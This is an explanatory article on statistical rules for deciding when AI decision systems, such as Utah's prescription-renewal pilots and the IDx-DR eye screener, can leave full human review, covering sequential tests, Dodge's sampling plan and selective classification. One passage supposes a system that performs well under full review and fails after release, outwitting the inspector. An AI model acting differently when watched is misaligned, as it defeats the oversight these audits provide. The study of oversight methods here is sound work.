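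Klie and colleagues applied the method to data annotation, which means labelling text or images to train AI systems. Experts often check a small sample of these labels but seldom have a statistical reason for its size. In one of the paper's examples, a batch of 1,000 labels is good if 1% are wrong and bad if 3% are wrong. If the experts tolerate rejecting a good batch 1% of the time and accepting a bad one 10% of the time, they need to check 428 labels and can accept the batch if they find no more than eight errors.

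The paper also tested the method on two published datasets whose error rates other researchers had already measured. One was a collection of news sentences, 6.4% of which had errors, and the method rejected it in almost all of 1,000 simulated inspections. The other was a collection of film reviews, 2% of which had errors. That rate falls between the good and bad rates, and the results were mixed, as intended, because the experts had said in advance that they would tolerate either answer in that range.

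Deciding whether a failure rate is low enough takes fewer cases than measuring it. Officials who would accept a failure rate of either 0.3% or 0.6% don't need to know which it is to decide on release. For the film reviews, a fixed-size acceptance test needed 682 labels, while estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have taken between 992 and 1,993, depending on the rate the experts assumed beforehand. Klie and colleagues report needing up to 50% fewer labels when the experts can also stop early.

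However, a factory buyer who uses acceptance sampling tests a sample from every delivery, and each decision covers only that delivery. Clinics that end review after 299 cases accept every future renewal on the evidence of one sample. They could follow factory practice more closely by treating each month's renewals as a new delivery and using the audit sample to decide whether the AI may continue without full review. In Utah, the monthly samples planned for Doctronic could supply the data.

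### A trial designed this way

IDx-DR, the best-known autonomous medical AI, went through a test of this kind in 2017. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness, and tells staff in a general practice whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No doctor looks at the photographs first. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test, which included 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The company, IDx, paid for the trial, and its founder was the paper's first author, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from the results until the end.

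The researchers set separate targets for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system refers, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. A patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight, while a needless referral takes up an appointment. A single rate of agreement, like Legion's, would have combined the two kinds of failure.

To succeed, the system had to show a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, each with 97.5% confidence. The researchers expected it to achieve 85% and 82.5%, and wanted at least an 85% chance of success if it did. This required 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. More people without the disease were needed mainly because the expected specificity was only five percentage points above the required minimum, compared with ten for sensitivity, and halving that gap roughly quadruples the count.

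People with the disease were harder to find, so partway through, the researchers began to recruit patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, who were more likely to have it. They could fully analyse the results of 819 people, including 198 with the disease. The system referred 173 of those 198. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and its specificity was 90.7%.

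The paper reports that the system exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The sensitivity estimate is above 85%, but its interval starts below 85%, so the trial showed with confidence that sensitivity exceeds 75%, but not that it exceeds 85%. The whole interval for specificity lies above the goal. Forty patients had no usable verdict from the specialists. When the researchers assumed that the AI was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still clearly above the 75% floor.

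The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. Its maker later renamed it LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. The company also accepts legal liability for the results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A competitor, EyeArt, received FDA clearance in 2020 after its own trial.

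Developers have continued to run trials with preset targets. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the company behind IDx-DR tested a new version, built for a cheaper handheld camera, on new patients at eight clinics in 2023. The FDA had helped to choose the endpoints. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three such trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Most of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

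Unlike in Utah's pilots, the researchers in these trials collected all their labelled cases before the system was on the market, at great expense, and the patients' ordinary care didn't depend on the AI's answer. Once such a system is in use, no specialist routinely checks its readings. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician increases the number of people screened but ends any continuing feedback. Utah's method of labelling cases during real use is slower for each company, but it needs no separate trial, and doctors can keep reviewing a sample afterwards.

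### Counting what people already know

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about a new system. A Bayesian statistician would object that people usually know something about it, and would express that knowledge as a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before the first case comes in. Updating the prior with the labelled cases directly gives the probability that the system fails too often, which is what officials ask for.

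A convenient family of priors works like adding imaginary cases to the real ones. If the prior is worth b cases without a failure, and doctors then check n real cases and find no failure, the upper bound is about 3/(n + b) instead of 3/n. Clinics with a tolerable rate of 1% and a prior worth 100 such cases would need 199 real cases instead of 299. A prior can also increase the number of real cases needed. If the record of earlier versions of the system justified a prior worth two failures in 100 cases, the clinics would need 374 real cases without a failure.

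Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the choice of prior can matter. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 167 patients receive a new dye for X-ray images and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and doctors would hardly expect the new one to be ten times worse. With a prior centred on the old dye's rate, the upper bound fell to 0.11%.

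That prior put a 95% chance on a rate below 0.75%, so officials who would tolerate 1% could have approved the dye before anyone had received it. A prior can therefore cut the required count to zero, and a company selling a product has an incentive to propose one that does.

Statisticians have tried to avoid the problem with neutral priors, which are meant to assume nothing, but Winkler and colleagues found that the common ones give very different results when doctors have seen no failures. For a tolerable rate of 1%, one popular prior requires 298 clean cases and another only about 190. The difference comes entirely from how each prior spreads probability across failure rates that nobody has observed.

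Winkler and colleagues still prefer a candid prior to a cautious bound, partly because of the experience of one of them, Smith, whose newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-alarm rate could be up to 3 in 13,000. Using that upper bound, the chance that she had the disease was under 2%, compared with about 5% using a prior based on what experts knew about the test. The bound made the danger look smaller because the more false alarms a test gives, the less likely any one alarm is to be real. So an upper bound suits a decision about release, but a clinic that wants to predict how many patients it will have to call back should use the average of the Bayesian result.

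For the Utah pilots, the natural source of a prior would be testing before launch, such as Nolla Health's 10,000 acne cases. If all of those had been right, and the state counted each as a hundredth of a live case, they would replace 100 live cases. If the state counted them in full, Nolla would need no live cases. Statistics can't determine the right discount, because it depends on how closely the test photographs resemble the ones patients send in. It would be safer for the state to set the discount before seeing the company's results, and to publish it.

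### Who can justify the tolerable rate?

Critics can accept the mathematics and still reject the tolerable failure rate it starts from. Nobody can prove that one wrong blood-pressure renewal in 100 is acceptable and one in 50 isn't. If officials halve the tolerable rate, the count doubles, so a precise figure like 299 depends on something close to a guess. Officials also have a political reason to avoid setting a rate, because whoever formally accepts one wrong renewal in 100 will have to explain that decision to the patient who receives the wrong one.

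Utah's officials have so far described the safety they require only in general terms. In its April 2026 letter to the medical licensing board, the Utah Department of Commerce said its task was to find out whether a company can use AI "safely enough" to deserve temporary relief from the rules. It added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. The state's AI office tells the public that it demands more evidence as the risk rises, but doesn't say how much more. Even the IDx-DR trial chose its figures partly for convenience. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the 85% and 82.5% figures reflected both regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol.

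Defenders reply that setting a quota also means choosing a tolerable failure rate, but without stating it. If doctors check 250 prescriptions in one of Doctronic's medication groups and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be 1.2%. At 1,000 renewals a month, that would be twelve wrong renewals. An official who accepts 250 clean cases as enough has accepted that risk, whether or not anyone calculated it. If the rate is written down, the licensing board can argue that twelve is too many for a blood thinner and ask for a larger count.

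This reply seems right, but it shows only that officials have to choose a rate, not that they know how to. They could reasonably start with the error rate of the people who do the work now. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand found 33%, 34% and 73% of the patients with retinopathy, which makes a floor of 75% look less arbitrary. Clinics could get a similar figure for prescription renewals by asking a second doctor to review several hundred that their own doctors had approved. If the second doctor found two in 100 to be wrong, the clinics would still have to decide whether an AI should match that rate or beat it.

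## The case for deciding as the cases come in

Officials who have chosen a tolerable failure rate don't have to fix the number of cases in advance. Doctors label renewals one at a time, and if the AI gets three of the first 30 wrong, the clinics could end the trial and skip the other 269 reviews. If it gets one wrong, they may want to see more than 299 cases before they decide. Specialists in sequential testing prefer a rule that the clinics can apply after every case to decide whether to end human review, reject the system, or label another case.

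### Checking until the result looks good

The clinics can't get such a rule by repeating an ordinary test until the system passes, because every check gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose Legion Health could keep adding requests until the overall agreement rate rose above 98%, its first pass mark. A system whose decisions doctors dispute 3% of the time would then pass about a third of the time, compared with 13% for a single attempt at 250 requests. A system with a disagreement rate of exactly 2% would be certain to pass eventually, because its running agreement rate would fluctuate around 98% and at some point exceed it.

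Testing the data repeatedly as they come in raises the risk of a false positive. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Armitage and colleagues published in 1969. For a standard test with a 5% risk, five equally spaced looks at the growing data raise the risk to 14.2%, 100 looks to 37.4%, and 1,000 looks to 53%. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

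Those figures are for measurements that follow a bell curve. For rare failures, the risk grows more slowly. If the clinics try the 299-case, 473-case and 628-case tests in turn, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 9.3% chance of passing at least one, compared with 5% for each test alone.

Medical researchers solve this by planning when to look at their data and requiring stronger evidence at each look. The team behind the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine planned five analyses of its trial data and lowered the permitted error at each. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives an example in which ten looks raise a 5% risk to nearly 20%, and a stricter threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The clinics could plan five looks and require 99% confidence at each, so that the five risks add up to no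 more than 5%. A system with no failures would then need 459 cases instead of 299. Later methods also let researchers change the dates of the looks, as long as the results don't influence the choice.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed a test that allows checking the results after every case. He described it in a September 1943 report, which was restricted because the US National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep the method from the enemy. He published it in 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

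The clinics start by naming a good failure rate and a bad one, as a buyer does in acceptance sampling. Suppose they choose 0.5% and 2%, and allow a 5% risk of accepting a bad system and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one. After every case they calculate how many times more likely the results so far would be from a bad system than from a good one. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. A correct renewal multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, because a bad system gets slightly fewer renewals right. A failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.005, or 4.

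The clinics end review when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and reject the system when it reaches 19. With no failures, the ratio falls to 1/19 after 194 cases. Each failure adds about 91 correct cases to that number, because a failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and a correct case multiplies it by 0.985. Two failures aren't enough to reject the system, because they raise the ratio to 16 at most. A third failure is enough if fewer than about 80 renewals have been right by then, and a fourth is enough if fewer than about 172 have.

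Doctronic's doctors disagreed with 9% of the renewals its AI recommended. If every disagreement counted as a failure, this test would probably have rejected the system after 30 or 40 cases.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis* reports that Wald's test considerably reduces the average number of observations. For the clinics, a fixed-size test with the same two risks would take about 520 cases and allow five failures. Wald's test takes about 335 cases on average for a system that fails 0.5% of the time and about 240 for one that fails 2% of the time. These are averages, and a trial can run well past 520 cases if the system's failure rate is between those two. Clinics with a fixed budget can set a maximum number of cases and keep review in place if they reach it without a verdict, which doesn't increase the risk of false release.

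The test has no guaranteed error rate for systems whose failure rate is between the good rate and the bad rate. In this example, a system that fails once in 100 cases is more likely to pass than not. If the clinics tolerate a failure rate of no more than 1%, they have to enter 1% as the bad rate and choose a lower good rate, such as 0.2%. With those rates, the system needs at least 366 clean cases before release.

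### Tests by betting

Statisticians have since turned Wald's ratio into a more flexible tool, which they explain as a bet. Suppose the clinics' medical director wants to discredit the claim that the system fails in at least 1% of cases. She starts with one imaginary dollar and stakes all her money on every case, in effect betting that the true failure rate is 0.2%. If the AI's decision is right, her money is multiplied by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%. If the decision is wrong, it is multiplied by 0.002/0.01, a loss of 80%.

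If the system fails exactly 1% of the time, the bet is fair. On average, one case multiplies her money by

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1.

Against a worse system, she loses money on average. Suppose she decides to stop when she has 20 dollars. She can't expect a profit from a fair or losing game, so on average she ends with at most the dollar she started with. If she reached 20 dollars more than 5% of the time, her average would be more than a dollar. So if the system fails at least 1% of the time, she has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 dollars, however long she plays. This is an example of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For any risk α, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 1/α dollars in a fair or losing game is at most α.

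The clinics can therefore end review when the director has 20 dollars. This takes 373 cases if there are no failures, and each failure adds 200 clean cases. The fixed test needs only 299, so being able to check the result after every case adds 74 cases when there are no failures. But a failure no longer ends the test. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases is certain to pass eventually, after about 470 cases on average, and one that fails once in 500 takes about 620.

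| True failure rate | Chance of passing the fixed 299-case test | Chance of ever passing the betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Certain |
| 0.2% | 55% | Certain |
| 0.7% | 12% | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A system that fails 0.7% of the time is good enough for the clinics, but it will probably never pass, because the director loses more on its failures than she wins on its correct decisions. She could bet on 0.5% instead. A system with no failures would then need 595 cases, each failure would add only about 138, and the 0.7% system would eventually pass. She could also split her dollar between the two bets, or change her bet as she learns. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed methods in which each bet depends on the results so far. The same methods can produce an upper bound on the failure rate that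 stays valid when updated after every case.

Statisticians call the running total of such a bet an e-process. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), the guarantee holds no matter when or why people stop or continue. The clinics could pause the trial over the summer because the doctors are away, or extend it because the licensing board asks for another month. If the results so far had influenced either decision, the calculation behind an ordinary test would no longer be valid.

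The director must still place each bet before anyone knows whether that decision was right, and she must count every labelled case. If the company could withdraw awkward cases after seeing the doctor's verdict, the game would no longer be fair. If the system changes, she starts again with one dollar.

In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, Shafer (2023) corrects a claim he admits making, that Ville's inequality "authorizes" people to keep collecting data. He writes that a theorem can't authorize anything. For the clinics, 20 dollars is strong evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but a person still has to sign the release.

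### Waiting for 250 clean cases in a row

Many people would find it more natural to use a simpler rule and end review once the AI has got 250 renewals in a row right, with the count going back to zero after any mistake. Every system that is ever right will pass this rule if the trial lasts long enough, even though the rule seems stricter than Doctronic's quota, which doesn't depend on how many mistakes the AI makes.

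The average wait is easy to work out. Let p be the failure rate, q = 1 − p the chance that a decision is right, and i the length of the run. Each attempt succeeds with probability qⁱ, so on average (1 − qⁱ)/qⁱ attempts fail first. Every failed attempt ends in one wrong renewal, and the system produces a wrong renewal once in 1/p cases. The average wait is therefore

(1 − qⁱ) / (p × qⁱ).

A system with a 1% failure rate takes about 1,130 cases on average to get 250 in a row right, and one with a 2% rate takes about 7,760. At a company with 1,000 renewals a month, the system with the 2% rate would pass the rule in under eight months on average, and about one such system in eight would pass within the first 1,250 cases.

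Repeating an ordinary test after every case isn't as bad as this. A system well above the tolerable rate can pass early through luck, but its growing record of mistakes makes a later pass less and less likely. Under the clean-run rule, the clinics discard that record after each mistake. By the time a system with a 2% error rate passes, doctors will typically have found more than 100 wrong renewals, none of which counts against it.

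*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, in which an agent earns more autonomy one skill at a time. The people in charge count how many outputs needed a human correction in each separate block of consecutive outputs, and one of them must also approve each promotion. If a scheme like this required no corrections in a block of 100, a skill that needed correcting 2% of the time would have a 13% chance of passing any given block, but a 76% chance of passing at least one block in ten. To avoid promoting a skill that passed by luck, the person approving the promotion would have to look at the earlier blocks as well as the latest one.

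### Dodge's plan

Harold Dodge, a pioneer of industrial quality control, used the clean-run rule in 1943 and made it safe by adding a way to return to full checking. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011), a survey of such methods, describes his plan. Inspectors on a production line check every item until they find i good ones in a row. They then check only a fraction f, chosen without bias. As soon as they find a bad item in this sample, they return to checking everything until they have another clean run.

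Dodge accepted that a bad process would sometimes get through. He aimed to limit the average share of bad items leaving the factory, across periods of both full checking and sampling. For the clinics, the equivalent is the share of all renewals that are wrong and uncorrected by a doctor.

The average period of full review lasts (1 − qⁱ)/(p × qⁱ) cases, as before. After release, doctors read a fraction f of the renewals and find that a fraction p of those are wrong, so they find a failure about once in 1/(fp) cases. That is the average length of a period of sampling, and a share 1 − f of its renewals go unread. Dividing the unread renewals by the total length of the two periods gives the long-run share that doctors don't read:

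(1 − f)qⁱ / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ).

A share p of these are wrong. The average outgoing failure rate is therefore

p × (1 − f)qⁱ / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ).

With a clean run of 250 and a sample of 5%, the plan gives these results:

| True failure rate | Average wait for 250 clean cases | Share of renewals that doctors read | Outgoing failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 280 | 6% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 16% | 0.42% |
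| 1% | 1,130 | 39% | 0.61% |
| 2% | 7,760 | 89% | 0.22% |
| 5% | 7.4 million | almost 100% | under 0.001% |

For any constant failure rate, the outgoing rate is at most about 0.61%, because a good system makes few mistakes and a bad one spends most of its time under full review, where doctors correct its mistakes. The outgoing rate is highest when the system fails about 1% of the time, since such a system is released fairly often and still does some harm afterwards. If doctors read 10% of renewals after release instead of 5%, the maximum falls to about 0.44%.

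Doctronic's contract already contains most of this plan, but not the automatic return to full review. The contract would have to add that, replace the quota with a clean run, and have doctors check renewals before they take effect throughout full review, not just for the first 250 patients. The state could then tell patients the highest average failure rate to expect, without knowing how good the AI is.

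A long-run average can hide periods of much higher risk. If doctors read a fraction f of renewals and a fraction p are wrong, a period of sampling lasts 1/(fp) cases on average, and a share p(1 − f) of those cases are both wrong and unread. Multiplying the two gives (1 − f)/f, which is 19 for a 5% sample. So about 19 wrong renewals go out unread before doctors find one, whatever the system's error rate. A system that fails 0.1% of the time takes about 20,000 renewals to produce them, and one that fails 2% of the time takes about 1,000. Patients who renew during those 1,000 have close to a 2% chance of getting a wrong renewal, even though the long-run average is 0.22%.

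The cap also holds only if doctors recognise and correct every failure they read, the failure rate is constant, and one failure does not make another more likely. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, calls a process that meets the last two conditions "in statistical control". *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that the plan still has a cap when the rate is not constant, but a different one. By the formula in Hryniewicz's survey, that cap is 7% for these settings. Reaching it would take a system that gets every renewal right during full review and every one wrong after release, so that 19 of every 270 renewals were wrong and unread. Critics have compared such a system to an opponent deliberately trying to outwit the inspector.

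Managers may object more to the sudden changes in workload. A clinic with 1,000 renewals a month would need doctors to check 50 of them in a normal month and all of them after a single failure. Hryniewicz considers this the plan's weakest point. Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, proposed a milder version in 1951, in which inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second bad item soon after the first. This prevents some false alarms but reacts more slowly if the process suddenly gets worse. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar compromise. It lets an operator withdraw an agent's authority faster than the agent earned it, and suggests waiting periods so that the agent doesn't repeatedly gain and lose authority.

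In 1975 the Russian statistician Belyaev changed the other half of the plan so that failures during full review accumulate. Under his rule the clinics begin by requiring 250 clean cases, and each failure adds another 250 to the number still outstanding. The betting test is similar, but each failure adds 200. A system that fails 2% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of leaving its first period of full review, and one that fails 1% of the time would have about an 11% chance. Under Dodge's rule, both are certain to leave it. But in the long run Belyaev's rule would also keep any system that fails more often than once per 250 cases under full review, including some that the clinics would tolerate.

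### Sequential rules for AI decisions

In 2026, researchers began applying these ideas directly to the release of AI systems. They have tested the ideas on existing datasets and in simulations, but not yet on a live service like Utah's.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) comes closest to the clinics' problem. A bank's software scores each payment, and the bank wants to approve low-scoring payments without an analyst. Analysts check a random sample, but they may learn only days later whether a payment was fraudulent. In each period, the bank uses the results that have arrived to calculate an upper bound on the share of fraud among the payments it would approve automatically. It automates their approval only if the bound is below its limit. Analysts review all other payments.

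Deng deals with repeated checking by dividing a total risk of 5% among all the looks the bank will ever take, with each look getting a smaller share than the last. The calculation must also allow for comparing up to 40 possible cutoffs for each of two actions. With a limit of 2%, a single test would need 149 checked payments without a fraud. By Deng's formula, with 40 cutoffs for each action, the bank needs 390 at the first look, 618 at the tenth and 857 at the 112th. The number needed only about doubles over more than a hundred looks.

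In one of Deng's worked examples, analysts had checked 6,643 online payments and found that 85 were fraudulent, a rate of 1.28%. An ordinary upper bound on that rate would be about 1.5%. Correcting for many looks at the data and many cutoffs raised the bound to 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the bank could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. Of these, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

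Deng replayed three public datasets with simulated checks:

| Data | Fraud limit | Payments handled automatically | Payments that people reviewed, including checks | Fraud among automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online purchases | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.38% |
| European card payments | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.013% |
| Blockchain transactions | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The automated share of card payments depended heavily on which payments were checked, ranging from about 33% to about 96% across ten random selections. In the blockchain data, the average error rate was below its limit, but the rate exceeded the limit in about a fifth of the periods that Deng examined. All these results assume that fraud is no more common now than in the older payments whose outcomes are known.

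Deng also shows that more random checks can reduce the reviewers' workload. For the online purchases, with results arriving three days late, people had to review 27% of payments when the bank checked a random 5%, but only 23% when it checked 10%, because the extra checks let the bank approve more payments automatically. When it checked 30%, the checks themselves raised the share people reviewed to 38%. The clinics face the same trade-off when they set the size of their audit sample.

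Bad systems can fail a sequential test much sooner than good ones can pass it. Zhou and colleagues let testers choose each case based on earlier results, so they can concentrate on the kinds of request they suspect the AI handles badly. The testers bet against the AI, as the director does, and sometimes reached a statistically sound conclusion after only 20 cases. The clinics could start with a test like this. A doctor who suspected that the AI mishandled patients with kidney disease could check in an afternoon. A pass is harder to interpret, because the testers may have looked in the wrong places, and cases chosen for their difficulty don't show the average failure rate.

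*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that gives developers, as they test a system, an upper bound on the chance of kinds of failure they haven't yet seen. The bound holds whenever they decide to stop testing. A system could have a low overall failure rate and still have many rare kinds of failure left to discover, so a developer might want to know both the failure rate and this bound before a release.

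Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, apply a betting test to a single piece of work. Their example is an AI that writes a program, receives a score from an automatic checker and tries again until the score is high enough. Every new attempt gives the AI another chance to get a high score for a wrong program by luck, which is the problem of repeated checking on a smaller scale. Cho and Sun compare each score with those of wrong programs that had also scored well, and release the program only when enough evidence has built up over several rounds. They report fewer wrong releases than with simpler stopping rules. Passing the test justifies releasing only that program, and the next program needs new evidence.

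The modern method closest to Dodge's plan is in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026). People check every decision in which the AI's confidence is below a cutoff, and spot-check the rest at random. When a spot check finds an error, the cutoff rises and people check more. When they find an error below the cutoff, the cutoff falls a little. The method needs no assumption about how often the AI fails or whether that rate changes, which removes the main weakness of Dodge's cap. It does assume that the person checking is always right.

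The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues is also different, because it limits the share of the AI's errors that nobody checks, not the share of all decisions that are wrong. If the clinics set that limit at 10%, about 100 errors would go unchecked in a system that made 1,000, and about one in a system that made ten. The guarantee becomes precise only after many errors. With spot checks of 5%, the proven margin around the target is more than 20 divided by the number of errors so far, so the clinics would need over 400 errors to be sure of coming within five percentage points of it. If the AI gets one renewal in 200 wrong, it would take more than 80,000 renewals to reach that many errors. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose a different error measure for systems that seldom fail.

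## The case for releasing only the cases the AI is sure of

The bank in Deng's study automated the payments that its software scored as safe and left the rest to analysts, so it never had to decide whether the software could handle payments in general. Many machine-learning researchers would do the same with any AI decision. They would decide case by case whether the AI is confident enough to act without a reviewer, rather than whether a whole task category is ready for release.

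Suppose the clinics' system gets 20 of 1,000 renewals wrong, which is twice the tolerable rate of 1%. A sound rule for the whole category would keep all 1,000 under review. But if the AI gives each renewal a confidence score, the clinics may find that 17 of the 20 failures are among the 400 renewals with the lowest scores. The other 600 contain three failures, a rate of 0.5%. The clinics could release those 600, which would cut the number of reviews by 60%, and doctors would still see most of the failures.

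### Selective classification

Statisticians have studied machines that may answer "don't know" since the 1950s. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the kind of software behind modern AI. Their selective classifier consists of a system that makes decisions and a rule that either issues each decision or withholds it. Coverage is the share of cases in which the rule issues the decision. Selective risk is the failure rate among those cases:

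selective risk = (share of all cases that are released and wrong) / coverage.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong. They used roughly 5,000 labelled photographs to find a cutoff that would keep selective risk below 1%, with 99.9% confidence. On another 5,000 photographs, the network decided 78.6% of the cases itself and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 2%, coverage rose to 84.7%.

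The confidence score doesn't have to be a true probability. A system that reports 99% confidence and is right nine times in ten can still be useful if its right decisions usually score higher than its wrong ones. A score that separates the two poorly reduces coverage, because the clinics must set a high cutoff to keep out the wrong decisions.

### Two cutoffs

The clinics may want different cutoffs for approving and refusing a renewal. Muric and Minton use a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the right answer is to be yes. The system outputs yes if the score is at or above an upper cutoff and no if it is below a lower one, and a person decides the cases in between. If the clinics don't want the AI to refuse anyone on its own, they can set the lower cutoff to zero.

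If the scores are exact, as Muric and Minton assume, 95% of requests with a score of 0.95 should be approved. For a request with score p, the more likely answer is then wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A doctor's check is therefore most useful at a score of 0.5 and adds very little near 0 or 1. If the clinics' doctors can check 200 requests a month, and a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal, they should check the 200 with scores closest to 0.5.

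The paper also applies this method to scores from the company's own software for matching records. People would have to check fewer than 3% of the pairs for the system to reach 0.985 on a common accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. But Muric and Minton had no correct answers to compare against for these records, so they calculated this result from the scores alone. The clinics couldn't justify release this way, because they don't yet know whether they can trust the scores.

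### From labelled cases to a cutoff

The clinics need a calibration set to choose a cutoff. Suppose they want 95% confidence that no more than 1% of released renewals are failures. The engineers freeze the system, and doctors label 2,000 renewals chosen at random. The clinics then list several cutoffs and test them from the highest down. For each cutoff, they count the renewals above it and the failures among them, and calculate the exact upper bound on the failure rate. They stop at the first cutoff whose bound is over 1% and use the last one that passed.

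| Cutoff | Renewals above it | Failures | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 0.75% | Passes |
| 0.98 | 650 | 1 | 0.73% | Passes |
| 0.97 | 900 | 2 | 0.70% | Passes |
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 7 | 1.09% | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 8 | 0.96% | Not tested |

In this invented example, the clinics choose 0.97 and release about 45% of renewals. They can't use 0.90, even though its bound is below 1%, because they had to stop at 0.95.

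Each extra cutoff the clinics test, like each extra look at the data, is another chance to pass by luck, so if they test several, they have to correct for it. The simplest correction divides the 5% risk equally among the cutoffs. With ten cutoffs, each has to pass at 99.5% confidence, which takes 528 cases without a failure instead of the 299 needed for a single cutoff. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a version of this correction. Their search halves the range at each step, so it tries only 13 cutoffs for 5,000 photographs, and they divide the risk by 13.

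Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order avoids the extra cases. A cutoff is truly unsafe if more than 1% of the renewals above it are wrong. The first unsafe cutoff on the list has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the clinics can reach later cutoffs only if it passes. If it fails, they stop at a safe cutoff or release nothing. The risk of choosing an unsafe cutoff is therefore at most 5%, however long the list is.

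*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents this as one form of a general method, which treats each cutoff as a claim to test and allows any procedure that limits the chance of accepting even one unsafe cutoff. The order in which the clinics test the cutoffs must not depend on the labels, but they can and should look at the scores beforehand. If they start at 0.999 and only 120 renewals score that high, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.5% even with no failures, so the test stops immediately and the clinics release nothing. For a 1% limit, at least 299 renewals must score above the first cutoff.

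### A guarantee on average

Another method can work with fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is. For the clinics, the loss could be 1 if a renewal is released and wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of labelled cases, B the largest possible loss and α the limit on the average loss. The clinics choose the lowest cutoff that satisfies

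(n/(n + 1)) × observed average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule adds one imaginary case to the calibration set to stand for the next patient. The clinics don't know that patient's loss yet, so they use the largest possible loss, B. If the cases are exchangeable, the next patient's renewal is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average. The argument also requires that raising the cutoff never increases any case's loss, which is true here because a higher cutoff can only remove renewals from the released group.

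With B = 1 and no failures, the condition becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 labelled cases. With fewer, the clinics can't release anything, even if the AI has made no mistakes. Each failure above the cutoff adds 100 to the minimum, so with 299 cases the clinics could accept two failures. For 95% confidence, Learn then Test needs 299 cases above the cutoff with no failures among them, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

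The smaller count provides a weaker guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal risk control averages over both the next case and all the calibration sets that the clinics might have drawn. A particular set can contain unusually few failures by chance. Suppose 100 clinics each have a system that fails 2% of the time and gives every renewal the same score, so that each clinic must release everything or nothing. With 99 labelled cases each, about 14 of the clinics will see no failures and release everything. Across all 100 clinics, 0.27% of renewals are both released and wrong, well within the 1% limit, but patients at those 14 clinics face a failure rate of 2%. With the 299-case test, a clinic would release such a system only about 0.2% of the time.

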